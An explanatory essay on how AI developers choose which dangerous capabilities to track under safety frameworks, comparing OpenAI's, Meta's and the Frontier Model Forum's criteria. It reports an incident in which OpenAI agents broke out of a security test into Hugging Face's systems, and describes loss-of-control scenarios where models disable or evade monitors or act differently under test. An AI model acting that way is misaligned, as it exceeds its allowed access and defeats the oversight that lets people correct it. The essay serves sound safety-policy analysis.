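# How AI developers decide which dangerous capabilities to track: the criteria of plausibility, measurability, severity, novelty and irremediability

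## What does it mean to track a capability, and why not track them all?

Companies that develop frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, test new models for a small number of dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to help someone make a biological weapon or carry out a cyberattack. Many of them publish a safety framework, a policy that lists these capabilities and commits the company to certain steps if a model becomes capable enough to pose a severe risk. The company regularly tests for the listed capabilities and promises to have safeguards ready before it releases a model that crosses a set level. It doesn't routinely do either for other capabilities, though it may deal with them in some other way. OpenAI's safety framework, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), gives five criteria for deciding which capabilities to track, which OpenAI wrote partly with an earlier framework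 from Meta in mind.

### Where safety frameworks came from

METR, a research organization that evaluates AI models, introduced the idea in 2023. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published the first framework that September under the name Responsible Scaling Policy, and OpenAI published the first version of its own on December 18. At an international summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, agreeing to publish such policies, and four more signed later. By December 2025, twelve companies had published one, including Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). The twelve policies most often cover biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research. Only some cover persuasion or autonomous replication, in which a model copies itself across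 servers and earns the money to keep running.

In *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025), the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, describes safety frameworks as an extra layer of scrutiny for the most severe, large-scale risks, on top of a company's ordinary risk management. Some of these risks come from capabilities that no model yet has, so developers make conditional commitments, under which the company must take certain precautions if a model can do a certain thing.

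### From a threat model to a release decision

OpenAI's framework shows how the steps fit together, for example when a person with a basic technical background wants to make a known biological weapon.

Deciding which capabilities to track begins with a threat model, an account of who or what could cause a given harm, by which steps, and what the AI system would contribute. Analysts can start from a catastrophe and ask how AI might help bring it about, or start from a model's abilities and ask how someone might misuse them. The Frontier Model Forum thinks good threat modeling usually combines the two. For example, a would-be attacker might lack expert knowledge and laboratory skill that a model could supply. OpenAI fears this would lead to more frequent terrorism by non-state groups using known biological agents.

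OpenAI derives two capability thresholds from the threat model, High and Critical. Each describes a level of ability at which OpenAI must apply set safeguards. A model reaches High in this area if it gives novices meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat, beyond what they could manage with unlimited access to the tools available in 2021. It reaches Critical if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it can complete the whole engineering process for a biological threat with no human involved.

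Nobody can test the High threshold directly, because that would mean letting novices try to build a weapon. OpenAI relies on capability evaluations, which are tests of what a model can do that give evidence of whether it has reached a threshold. Experts in the field write questions on each stage of the process, from the first idea to the release of the agent, including how to troubleshoot laboratory work. Other tests check whether the model can operate relevant tools. OpenAI runs these tests on a version of the model that almost never refuses, to find out what a determined attacker could extract. It starts with automated tests and sets in advance the score that would signal a possible crossing of the threshold. If the results leave doubt, OpenAI can commission slower and more expensive work, such as laboratory studies or attempts by outside experts to draw out the capability. It treats the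 results of any single round of testing as a lower bound on the model's capability, since better techniques may later bring out more.

The results go to the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of leaders from across OpenAI. The group weighs them with all the other evidence, including the quality of the tests, before it decides whether the model has crossed the threshold.

If it has, OpenAI must protect the model against theft and show that its safeguards reduce the risk sufficiently before release. It might train the model to refuse dangerous requests, monitor use and block offenders, or restrict access to people it has reason to trust. The advisory group reviews the evidence that these measures work and makes a recommendation. OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision and can act without the group. A board committee can review that decision, and the board can reverse it. A Critical model also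 requires safeguards during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. When OpenAI published the framework, it had not yet specified those safeguards for biology, and it committed to halting further development until it had.

OpenAI wrote in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that its models had approached the High threshold for biology in June 2025, and that it had responded by expanding its testing and strengthening its safeguards. The technology site Notebookcheck reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, reached the High threshold but not the Critical one for biological and chemical risk.

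### Tracked, researched, or neither

OpenAI calls an area that goes through this whole process a Tracked Category. The three in its 2025 framework are biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI measures all three for every frontier model it plans to release publicly and for some systems it uses only internally. It also measures them for updates to existing models that bring unexpectedly large gains. For major releases, the company promises to publish the scope of its tests, the evaluations for each Tracked Category, and its reasons for going ahead.

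A Research Category is an area that could contribute to severe harm but does not meet the criteria for tracking. OpenAI promises to improve the threat model for each such area, develop better tests, and share summaries of its findings where feasible. It sets no High or Critical threshold for these areas, so no test result triggers a fixed set of safeguards the way a High result in biology does. A Research Category can still affect how OpenAI responds to a model. Long-range Autonomy, for example, covers a model's ability to carry out a long series of harmful actions without human direction. If a model has that ability and also reaches High in a Tracked Category, the framework lists as a potential response a report on how OpenAI would keep the model from causing severe harm on its own.

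An area with neither label falls outside the framework, as persuasion has since April 2025. OpenAI still has rules against using its products to manipulate political views, and it investigates influence operations, but the framework does not require it to measure a new model's persuasive power or to delay a release because of the results. OpenAI can test for any capability it likes, so the three positions differ mostly in what it has committed to do in advance.

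### The case for a short list

The most obvious reason to keep the list short is that tracking a capability can force a developer to slow or pause its work. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out a Critical level of cyber capability in Astra, a model still in development. It paused any internal work with the model that did not meet stricter security requirements. OpenAI's framework required the company to slow development until it had the right safeguards, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

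Eleven days later, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, on its latest models intended for release. New monitoring added roughly 20% to the cost of running the monitored models, though this varied widely between tasks. OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold, and the company restarted it on August 28. On September 1, in *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI placed Astra at Critical for cybersecurity and judged its safeguards sufficient for release. It also warned users that the extra checks would sometimes slow or stop legitimate work.

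The cybersecurity threshold does not explain all of this. OpenAI linked the two-week pause to an incident in which its AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a security test. Astra was not involved in the break-in. Another reason to be cautious about using the episode to argue for a short list is that most of the burden arose because a model neared or crossed a threshold. A category that no model is near takes much less work. But someone must still maintain its threat model and run its tests on each covered release, and OpenAI now releases models so often that it has turned to automated tests to keep up.

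Developers also have limited staff time. When OpenAI introduced its first list in *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), it wanted to "go deep" in each category and test for the worst case. That takes specialists, tests written for the field, and sometimes a copy of the model trained further to bring out the capability. Tests written for biology are of little use for cybersecurity. With a fixed number of staff, a longer list would mean shallower work on each entry, including those where a mistake could kill the most people. OpenAI similarly defends its high bar for severity as a way to give the worst risks attention in proportion to their size.

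The last argument for a short list is that a developer can justify the strongest precautions only for some harms. Under a safety framework, a company may have to withhold a product or stop training a model, and in 2023 OpenAI called pausing a last resort. The Frontier Model Forum holds that such measures suit harms that are very large and possibly irreversible, where there may be no time to react. It adds that governments in different countries generally recognize these risks, whereas culture may shape how people see other harms from AI. If a company applied the same rule to every harm its models might cause, it would probably have to stop work constantly or interpret the rule so loosely that it gave little protection against a pandemic. This is a good reason to reserve halting for a few risks, but a weaker reason to leave other risks unmeasured, since a company can test for a capability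 without promising to stop because of it. The Forum also represents the firms that a longer list would burden.

### What a short list can miss

The general worry about a short list is that capabilities left off it get less scrutiny, which can keep them off. If a developer doesn't routinely measure a capability, it learns less about how fast that capability is growing, and outsiders have no regular results to compare across models. Evidence that might justify adding the capability then builds up slowly or comes from actual harm.

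Developers can answer that other policies cover the capabilities they don't track. OpenAI notes that its wider safety work deals with many harms that fall below the framework's threshold, and the Frontier Model Forum makes the same point about developers in general. This answer is reasonable but incomplete, because those policies don't have to include anything like the commitment to hold back a model until safeguards are ready.

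The Hugging Face incident offers indirect evidence on the worry. OpenAI had concentrated its monitoring on the activities it considered riskiest, and did not cover all training and testing in which models used tools. It was not monitoring the model that broke out because it had underestimated what the model could do, as chief scientist Jakub Pachocki explained in The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026). Cybersecurity was already a Tracked Category, so a longer list would not have helped. OpenAI had misjudged where the danger was, and a developer makes the same kind of judgment when it leaves a capability off its list. OpenAI has since said that it needs a broader approach and will revise the framework.

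### The list of December 2023

OpenAI's first list had four categories, and the company described four levels of risk for each, from low to critical. The descriptions of the high level give a sense of the kinds of risk it had in mind.

| Category in 2023 | What it covered | What a model at the high level could do |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Use of a model to break into or disrupt computer systems | Develop valuable new attacks on well-defended targets without human help, or carry out a detailed attack plan from start to finish |
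| CBRN (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats) | Help in creating such threats | Enable an expert to develop a new kind of threat, or anyone with basic training in a relevant field to create one |
| Persuasion | Convincing people to change their beliefs or act on them | Produce content as persuasive as a "country-wide change agent" |
| Model autonomy | Acting without supervision, including self-replication and AI research | Complete open-ended research tasks that mark a significant step toward improving itself |

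OpenAI rated each model before and after applying safeguards. It could release a model only if every category was rated medium or below after safeguards, and could continue developing one only if every category was rated high or below. OpenAI described its levels and thresholds as speculative and expected to refine them.

In the document, OpenAI also gave three reasons for dividing up the risks this way: further training can bring out one capability without the others, each field needs its own experts, and narrow safeguards disrupt a product less than broad ones. It acknowledged that the categories could interact and that it wanted a fairly compact set. These reasons for grouping risks give little help in deciding whether a new risk belongs on the list. On that question, OpenAI explained only that it had looked for the smallest set of "tripwires" that any catastrophe it could reasonably envision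 would have to set off. It defined a catastrophic risk as one that could cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, or severe harm or death to many people. It applied that definition loosely, as the entry for persuasion shows. In explaining the high risk level, OpenAI referred to dramatic effects on elections and democracy but did not say how these would lead to deaths or to losses on that scale.

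OpenAI considered the list "almost certainly not exhaustive" and added a process for dangers that nobody had yet identified, which it called unknown unknowns. Its Preparedness team, which ran the evaluations, was to watch for new kinds of risk and for misuse of released models. To add a category, the team had to present the evidence for and against it to the Safety Advisory Group, and OpenAI's leadership would decide. (The Next Web reported that OpenAI dissolved the team in July 2026.) The 2023 document did not specify what the team had to show about a new risk, beyond the general definition of catastrophe. OpenAI first published such conditions in April 2025.

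## Which criteria have developers published, and where did they come from?

Meta published conditions of this kind ten weeks before OpenAI, which borrowed from them. The Frontier Model Forum described similar features that June, and Meta later revised its own text. The four documents share much of their wording, but some small differences affect which risks a company tracks.

### Meta's four criteria

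Meta signed the Seoul commitments in May 2024 and published its Frontier AI Framework on February 3, 2025. Meta (2025) first named the catastrophes it wanted to prevent, then worked out how AI could help cause each one and what abilities a model would need. It started from outcomes, reasoning that the ones worth preventing tend to stay the same while capabilities change as the technology develops.

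One of these outcomes is a fully automated break-in at a large company whose network follows the best security practices. In Meta's threat scenario for this outcome, AI runs the whole operation, from entry to ransom demand or theft of trade secrets, and does so very quickly or for far less than criminals charge for the same service.

An outcome belongs on Meta's list if it is plausible, catastrophic, net new, and instantaneous or irremediable. An outcome is plausible if Meta can identify a causal path to it and define at least one scenario along that path that can be simulated. A catastrophic outcome has large-scale, devastating and potentially irreversible effects. An outcome is net new if nobody can bring it about "as described" with existing tools and resources. Criminals already break into company networks, for example, so an automated break-in is net new only if its scale, its cost or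 the kind of attacker who could manage it is new. An outcome is instantaneous or irremediable if people feel its catastrophic effects at once, or if those effects are inevitable because no feasible measure could remedy them.

Meta wanted workable criteria that would let it base decisions on evidence. It also wanted to concentrate on cyberattacks and on chemical and biological weapons, rather than spread its efforts over "theoretical risks" that its technology might never pose. Meta also had a commercial interest in strict criteria, because it planned to keep releasing its models openly, and the framework barred the release of any model that gave significant help with a listed scenario until Meta had reduced the risk.

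### OpenAI's five criteria

OpenAI was already revising its framework when Meta's appeared. Four days later, in an update for the AI summit in Paris, OpenAI (2025) wrote that it was working on a new version with refined risk thresholds and safeguards. It published that version on April 15, with selection criteria among the main changes. Under this text, OpenAI tracks a capability if it creates a risk that meets five criteria:

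1. Plausible: OpenAI can identify a causal path by which frontier AI would enable a severe harm in the area.
2. Measurable: OpenAI can build or adopt tests of capabilities that "closely track the potential for the severe harm".
3. Severe: the area contains a plausible threat model that would lead to the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or to hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage.
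4. Net new: nobody can currently bring about the outcome as described with existing tools, such as those available in 2021, and without frontier AI. The description can include the scale, the cost and who is responsible.
5. Instantaneous or irremediable: once the outcome occurs, people feel its severe harms immediately, or the harms are inevitable because no feasible measure could remedy them.

OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that Meta's framework had informed these criteria "in part". This understates Meta's influence, since the last two criteria follow Meta's text almost phrase for phrase. The main criterion OpenAI added is measurability.

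The criteria are one part of what OpenAI calls a holistic risk assessment. For this assessment, OpenAI draws on its own research and, where appropriate, on academics, independent experts, the Frontier Model Forum and the US government. If OpenAI concludes that a capability poses a real risk of severe harm, it "may decide" to make it a Tracked Category or a Research Category. It reviews the tracked list periodically and whenever it learns something significant.

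### The Frontier Model Forum's four features

By June 2025, all the members of the Frontier Model Forum (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) had safety frameworks. In a report that month, the Forum surveyed how they chose risks and concluded that frameworks are "especially valuable" for risks with four features: the AI model adds to the risk that existing tools already create, the harm could be severe and large in scale, there is a credible path to that harm, and the harm could be instantaneous or irreversible.

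The Forum offers these features mainly to explain why some risks get special treatment. It doesn't tell its members to exclude a risk that lacks one. Later in the report, though, it recommends using the same features to decide whether newly identified risks "warrant formal inclusion", which comes close to using them as a test.

The Forum's criteria resemble Meta's and OpenAI's, but this is weak evidence that the criteria are right, since the Forum was describing what its members already did. The Forum also points to an older precedent for the general approach in the nuclear, financial and national security sectors, which separate manageable risks from those that need exceptional precautions.

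### Meta's second version

Meta has since renamed its document the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*. The Forum still listed it under the old name in June 2025, so the new version came later. The new version keeps all four criteria and changes only the definition of "net new", which no longer counts general-purpose AI among existing tools. OpenAI's text had already excluded frontier AI in similar words.

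Meta also added a group of possible catastrophes that need more research before it can measure them rigorously. This group plays the same role as OpenAI's Research Categories, and Meta describes it in similar language. Meta seems to have borrowed from OpenAI here, after OpenAI had earlier borrowed from Meta.

Meta changed its list more than its criteria. It added loss of control, a situation in which people lose the ability to direct, modify, contain or shut down AI systems and cannot feasibly regain it. Meta chose to track two earlier failures rather than list the catastrophes that might follow, many of which it thinks nobody can reasonably foresee. The two failures are losing the ability to evaluate a model's safety before deployment and losing the ability to monitor a model in operation.

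Meta added loss of control to its list of risks but left its criteria almost unchanged, and the new risk fits them awkwardly. The criteria require a causal path to a catastrophic outcome, but Meta traces the path only as far as the failed safeguard and assumes that catastrophe would eventually follow. Meta also accepts that the timing of the harm may be unforeseeable, so the risk hardly qualifies as instantaneous. It could still qualify as irremediable, because Meta defines loss of control as something people cannot feasibly reverse.

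### How the criteria differ

| | Meta, February 2025 | OpenAI, April 2025 | Frontier Model Forum, June 2025 | Meta, second version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Path to harm | A causal path, with a scenario that Meta can simulate | A causal path that frontier AI enables | A credible path, even if the harm is unlikely | As in February 2025 |
| Measurement | No separate criterion | Tests that closely track the potential for severe harm | Not among the features | No separate criterion |
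| Size of harm | Large-scale and devastating, with no figure | Thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars | Severe harm to many people, or tens of billions of dollars | As in February 2025 |
| Novelty | Impossible with existing tools | Impossible with existing tools, such as those of 2021, without frontier AI | Greater risk than existing tools create | Impossible with existing tools without general-purpose AI |
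| Speed or permanence | Immediate, or beyond remedy | Immediate, or beyond remedy | Could be instantaneous or irreversible | As in February 2025 |
| Must a risk meet every criterion? | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

Only OpenAI makes measurability a separate criterion, but Meta builds a similar requirement into plausibility. Meta runs simulations to test whether a model would make a threat scenario possible. Under the 2025 version of its framework, Meta first checks whether the model has all the abilities the scenario requires and, if it does, tests further. Each scenario covers an essential part of the path to a catastrophe, so if the model can't get an attacker through that part, Meta concludes that the attacker still can't cause the catastrophe. OpenAI's criterion allows tests that don't simulate an attack, such as a set of questions about laboratory work, if the scores closely track the danger.

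The companies also put this requirement under different criteria, which matters when there is a clear path from a capability to a disaster but nobody knows how to test for it. Meta's wording would class such a risk as not plausible, because Meta can't simulate a scenario. OpenAI's would class it as plausible but not measurable, which is more accurate and leads naturally to a Research Category.

Meta's second version reaches much the same result through its new research group. In that version, Meta also says it chose its two loss-of-control failures partly because the pathways are "identifiable and measurable". So Meta does select for measurability in practice, although measurability is not on its list of criteria.

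OpenAI's descriptions of this requirement don't quite match. The criterion requires only that OpenAI can build or adopt suitable tests. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI's announcement of the new framework, describes Tracked Categories as areas where the company already has "mature evaluations and ongoing safeguards". A capability that OpenAI knows how to test but has not yet tested would meet the criterion without fitting that description.

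The Forum probably leaves out measurability because the features it lists describe the danger itself, while measurability depends on the state of testing. It notes that estimates of risk from frontier AI are still mostly qualitative. It goes further than either company on plausibility by stating that a risk can be credible even if it is unlikely. It also warns developers against becoming too speculative, but does not suggest how much speculation is too much.

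The severity criteria differ most obviously in their dollar figures. OpenAI's is in the hundreds of billions, the Forum's is in the tens of billions, and Meta gives none. Severity also overlaps with other criteria. Meta mentions irreversible effects under severity and covers permanence again in its last criterion. OpenAI removed that repetition but introduced another. Its definitions of "plausible" and "severe" both require a believable route to severe harm, so the severity criterion mainly adds the dollar figure.

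The wording of the novelty criterion changed most. Meta's first version compares an outcome with what people can do using "existing tools and resources" and does not mention AI. Read literally, this means a danger stops being net new once somebody releases a model that can cause it, because the model is then an existing tool. OpenAI avoids the problem by excluding frontier AI and giving 2021 as an example baseline. Meta's second version excludes general-purpose AI but gives no date.

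A smaller edit to the same criterion could also let in more risks. Meta's first version lists scale, attacker and cost as the only ways an outcome can be new. Its second version gives them as examples, as does OpenAI, which introduces them with "including". Under Meta's later wording, an attack that was new only because it was much harder to detect could qualify.

Meta and OpenAI use almost the same criterion for speed and permanence, which a harm meets if it is either immediate or permanent. The Forum's version is looser because it includes harms that are only "potentially irreversible". The Forum justifies the criterion by saying that such harms typically come without adequate warning.

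The companies also apply their criteria at different levels. Meta judges each outcome separately, while OpenAI judges a whole area of capability, which qualifies if just one risk in it meets all five criteria. Most cyberattacks are neither severe by OpenAI's definition nor irremediable, but cybersecurity can still qualify as a Tracked Category because of the worst ones. This makes OpenAI's list broader than readers might expect from its strict criteria.

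### Which documents require every criterion

In both versions of its framework, Meta says it "seeks" to consider risks that "satisfy all four criteria". In the second version, it adds that some catastrophic harms will not meet the criteria, for example because they unfold gradually or because people can partly repair them. Meta calls these harms serious and leaves them to its other safety processes. It also promises to include any further risk that its threat modeling identifies and that meets all four criteria.

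OpenAI likewise requires a risk to meet all five criteria, though the phrase "may decide" leaves it some discretion. The Forum does not require a risk to have every feature it lists, and its list is not binding.

### The announced rewrite

On August 18, 2026, OpenAI announced that it would change its framework. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the company was already rewriting the framework, which mostly dated from 2023, because models were approaching or reaching its critical thresholds. The selection criteria date from after 2023.

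OpenAI described the plan in more general terms, saying it wanted the framework to bring together safeguards across training and deployment and to better reflect what future models can do and the environments they work in. It gave no date and did not mention the criteria. The Hugging Face break-in and the evidence about Astra had both exposed dangers in training and testing models inside the company, so a revision could greatly change how OpenAI protects that work without changing how it chooses which risks to track.

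In its April 2025 framework, OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the document again before any model reached a Critical level. It doesn't seem to have done so. When OpenAI placed Astra at Critical on September 1, 2026, it cited the framework and linked to the April 2025 version.

Later that month, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to document their safety arguments before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally, these would be safety cases, which are structured, evidence-based arguments about risk used in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI wrote that it was still working on a framework to codify the practice. It is unclear whether that framework will be part of the revised Preparedness Framework or a separate document.

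OpenAI published a separate *Frontier Governance Framework* in 2026 to set out how it meets legal requirements in California and the European Union. OpenAI notes that this framework overlaps in some areas with the Preparedness Framework.

No replacement for OpenAI's April 2025 text appeared among the posts on the company's *Safety* news page between October 7 and November 9, 2026. On November 18 the company published *Managing frontier AI risk*, an overview of its safeguards from a model's research stage through internal use to release. The April 2025 text therefore still appears to be in force, with all five criteria unchanged.

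## When is a path from an AI capability to severe harm plausible enough?

OpenAI's first criterion requires only that someone can identify a causal path from frontier AI to a severe harm. It sets no minimum probability, and neither does Meta's version. A path with a one-in-a-thousand chance of disaster can therefore pass if each step makes sense, but a widely feared catastrophe doesn't pass unless someone can explain how a model would cause it. The harm also doesn't need a precedent, since OpenAI notes that new risks may call for significant safeguards against harms that have never happened.

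### Tracing a path step by step

Threat modeling means finding and describing a path from an AI capability to severe harm. Analysts who work backwards start with an outcome, such as many deaths from a known biological agent. They then choose an attacker, because how much a model helps depends on who is using it. Meta distinguishes small cells of people with low or moderate skill from well-resourced groups of experts. A model that explains graduate-level biology in simple terms could help the small cells but teach the experts nothing new.

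Next, the analysts divide the attack into stages. OpenAI's biological tests cover ideation, acquisition, magnification, formulation and release. At each stage, the analysts ask what normally stops this actor and whether a model could remove the obstacle. A model might help someone work out why a laboratory procedure failed or, with the right tools, order materials over the internet, but it can't provide a laboratory. Similarly, Meta leaves nuclear weapons off its main list because it thinks limited access to materials holds attackers back more than a lack of expert knowledge does.

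Analysts can also work forwards from a capability. In *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, an essay for the Carnegie Endowment think tank, Karnofsky (2024) asks what risks would arise if a model matched a certain kind of human expert and many people could run copies of it. This can uncover dangers that nobody would think of when listing catastrophes. Working backwards from a catastrophe keeps analysts from spending time on capabilities that lead to nothing serious.

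Evidence for each step comes from several kinds of work. The Frontier Model Forum lists forecasts, expert surveys, tabletop exercises that simulate an attack, and the history of similar technologies. Karnofsky describes researchers who study past catastrophes and estimate how the risk of similar events would change if more people could cause them.

In practice, a path counts as plausible when a group of people chosen by the developer finds it convincing, and outsiders usually can't check that judgment. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group approves the threat models for the company's Tracked Categories. Meta withholds the full steps of its scenarios for security reasons, and acknowledges that experts disagree considerably about how AI capabilities will develop and when.

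### How improbable can a plausible path be?

Suppose an attack has five necessary steps, and each has a 50% chance of success once the earlier ones have worked. The chance of completing all five is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or about 3%, even though no single step is far-fetched.

A capability could still be worth tracking even if an attack that uses it is unlikely to succeed. If a successful attack would kill 10,000 people, a 3% chance of success amounts to 300 expected deaths per attempt. If twenty groups each tried once, independently, the chance that at least one would succeed is about 46%.

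The developer also needs to know how much of the risk comes from its model. Suppose that without the model, the hardest of the five steps had a 10% chance of success. The whole attack would then succeed about 0.6% of the time. Raising that step's chance to 50% makes the attack five times as likely to succeed, even though the model doesn't help with the other four.

A real attacker can retry a failed step or find another route, which raises the chance of success, but analysts may also have overlooked a step, which lowers it. The overall estimate also depends heavily on the guess for each step. A 30% chance at each step gives 0.2% overall, and a 70% chance gives 17%. Experts could easily disagree by that much about steps that nobody has tried with a model's help. Nuclear engineers can often base such estimates on components' past failure rates, but AI developers mostly rely on qualitative judgment.

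This is a good reason not to write a minimum probability into the criterion. If OpenAI required a 1% chance, for example, it would have to decide which risks pass using guesses that nobody could check. But without any minimum, almost any coherent story can pass, so developers have to rely mostly on the other criteria to rule risks out.

Karnofsky accepts a lower likelihood for threats that would do more damage. He looked for threats with a "nontrivial" likelihood of causing more than $100 billion in damage, or a "substantial" likelihood of causing more than $10 billion, but he doesn't put a number on either word. He thinks that, in principle, precautions should reduce expected damage by more than they cost, counting the benefits lost when a developer delays or restricts a model. By that standard, a 3% chance of $100 billion in damage would justify spending up to about $3 billion on safeguards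 that removed the risk entirely.

### Keeping speculation off the list

The main argument for requiring a path is that people can imagine endless ways for a powerful AI system to cause a catastrophe, and a developer can't prepare for all of them. Without a path, a developer also can't tell which safeguards to build or how to test them. Before a release, OpenAI identifies the plausible ways a severe harm could happen, matches safeguards to each, and decides how to measure whether the safeguards work. For example, OpenAI can monitor use or train the model to refuse if the danger is that a malicious user will ask for help, and it can restrict the model's permissions if the danger is that the model will act on its own.

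Karnofsky offers a more detailed way to control speculation. The Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), his earlier essay, explains how a company or regulator could contain the spread of expertise in weapons of mass destruction without burdening models that pose no such risk. It would name a "tripwire" capability, and only a model with that capability would need the costly safeguards. In the later essay, he notes that companies had published their tripwires with little explanation of how they chose them, though he doesn't fault them for moving quickly. He proposes five conditions for a good one:

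1. It is connected to a plausible threat model, in which a widely available model with the capability and no special safeguards would add to the risks society already faces.
2. Reducing the risk to a low level could require difficult safeguards.
3. Without those safeguards, the potential damage is very high.
4. The description can guide the design of "limit evals", the hardest tests of the capability that developers could, in principle, run and use for key decisions.
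5. The capability might emerge relatively soon.

OpenAI's criteria, published four months later, have no equivalent of the second or fifth condition. Karnofsky includes the second because a company can apply a cheap and easy fix without committing in advance to hold back a model.

The fifth condition limits speculation the most. Karnofsky mostly considers abilities that at least some humans already have, and he imagines an AI system that works through a computer, as a remote employee would. He makes exceptions for abilities far beyond any human expert's, but only if he can state them in numbers and sketch how to measure them. These rules are easier to apply than the Frontier Model Forum's general warning against speculation, but they could exclude a danger with no human equivalent until someone finds a way to measure it.

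Karnofsky expects that threat modeling will never be as rigorous as people would like, and that developers and governments will still have to judge how much risk to accept.

### Paths that nobody has described

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, thinks the whole approach is mistaken. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, he argues that defending only against moves one can "lay out in detail" is doomed, especially where models act autonomously, because a sufficiently capable system may find a way that its developers didn't think of. He was thinking particularly of autonomous replication, which OpenAI had just made a Research Category.

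He also objects that OpenAI applies the same filter twice. It chooses its Tracked Categories by looking for identifiable paths to harm, then chooses safeguards by listing the plausible ways each harm could occur, so both steps would miss a path that nobody thought of.

The 2025 framework also dropped the explicit mention of unknown unknowns. Mowshowitz thinks OpenAI had been right to treat them as a category of threat before identifying any, and that it now plans only to revise the framework once they become known. He overstates the change somewhat, because the 2023 framework set risk levels for its four categories but not for unknown unknowns, so they never had a threshold that could stop a release. OpenAI did remove an explicit commitment to keep looking for them.

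Developers can reply that they revise their lists and study some risks before tracking them. OpenAI reviews its Tracked Categories periodically, and its Research Categories cover several dangers whose paths to severe harm are still unclear, including models that undermine their own safeguards. Meta holds workshops with experts to look for new catastrophic risks and runs threat modeling exercises on models with new capabilities. The Frontier Model Forum says some developers also study how people use released models.

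This reply works if the warning comes before the harm. But the frameworks focus on immediate or irremediable harms, which may come with little warning. If the first sign of a new danger is the catastrophe itself, it is too late to revise the list. A Research Category doesn't fully solve this problem, because somebody still has to think of the danger and name it.

Meta comes closer to providing for unknown risks in general. It admits that it can't anticipate every scenario, and its critical risk level mentions new catastrophic risks whose likelihood or severity it can't estimate with current methods. But the wording ties those risks to threat scenarios that Meta has already identified, so it's unclear how much the provision adds.

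Mowshowitz's objection concerns paths that nobody has written down, but a developer may also describe a path and not take it seriously enough. OpenAI warned in its April 2025 framework that a model with strong cyber skills and long-range autonomy might get past the sandboxes and monitoring meant to contain it. More than a year later, OpenAI still underestimated the model that took a similar path and broke into Hugging Face's systems. "For AI, you should expect the unexpected," chief scientist Jakub Pachocki told reporters afterwards, according to The Next Web.

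### Preparing for failures with unknown causes

Nuclear regulators have dealt with a similar problem. They license a reactor against "design-basis" accidents, which the plant must withstand without endangering the public. Designers don't fully allow for accidents that regulators consider too unlikely. In 2011, the Fukushima Daiichi plant lost its backup power to a tsunami higher than its designers had assumed, and three reactors melted down. The next year, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission ordered American plants to prepare to keep their fuel cool after extreme events beyond the design basis. Operators bought portable pumps and generators, which help regardless of what cut the power.

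AI developers can similarly prepare for a failure without knowing its cause. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI began to require monitoring of all reinforcement learning and evaluations in which a model uses tools and is at least as capable as OpenAI's Sol. The monitors look for unauthorized access, data theft, destructive behavior and attempts to defeat safeguards.

The comparison with nuclear power is limited because a general-purpose model has far more possible uses than a reactor, and its developer has little history to go on. A reactor has one purpose, and engineers have long records of how its parts fail, so a regulator can estimate how unlikely an excluded accident is.

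Meta reasons similarly about loss of control, which it added to its framework on April 7, 2026. It found in its research that many of the ways people could lose control of AI involve the failure of the same few control mechanisms, so it tracks two such failures. Meta could lose the ability to evaluate models before deployment if new capabilities emerged faster than it could test them, or if models behaved differently in tests than in use. It could lose the ability to monitor a model in operation if the model disabled the monitors or learned to evade them.

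It's doubtful that this meets Meta's plausibility criterion. Meta can simulate the required scenarios, for example by testing whether a model can carry out a second, conflicting task alongside its main one. The causal path to a catastrophe is harder to establish. If the outcome is the failure itself, the path is clear, but the failure isn't yet a catastrophe because a company that can't monitor a model may still be able to switch it off. If the outcome is the harm that follows, the path is missing the step from the failure to that harm.

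Meta fills that gap by assuming that catastrophe would eventually follow, because it thinks AI systems outside human control can't realistically be expected to always perform as intended. This is a good reason to worry, but it doesn't describe how the harm would happen, so a strict reading of the criterion excludes loss of control.

Meta was probably right to include it anyway. If many different catastrophes depend on the same safeguard failing, a developer can protect that safeguard without describing each catastrophe, which partly answers Mowshowitz. Meta could make its criterion fit this decision by accepting paths that end with such a safeguard failing. OpenAI has a nearly identical plausibility criterion but treats a model's ability to undermine safeguards as a Research Category, partly because it uses that label for abilities that don't cause harm directly.

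The approach still depends on choosing the right safeguards to watch. Meta found that many paths pass through the same mechanisms, but it doesn't claim that all of them do. It left one failure, losing the ability to contain a model, for further research because it didn't yet have mature tests for it. That failure is the closest of those Meta describes to what happened to OpenAI a few months later, when an OpenAI model got out of a test and into another company's systems.

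### The cryptographic weaknesses of December 2026

In a joint statement on December 5, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). The weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics and have always existed. The companies don't consider them an immediate threat to the public, and the newer US standards designed to resist quantum computers don't have them.

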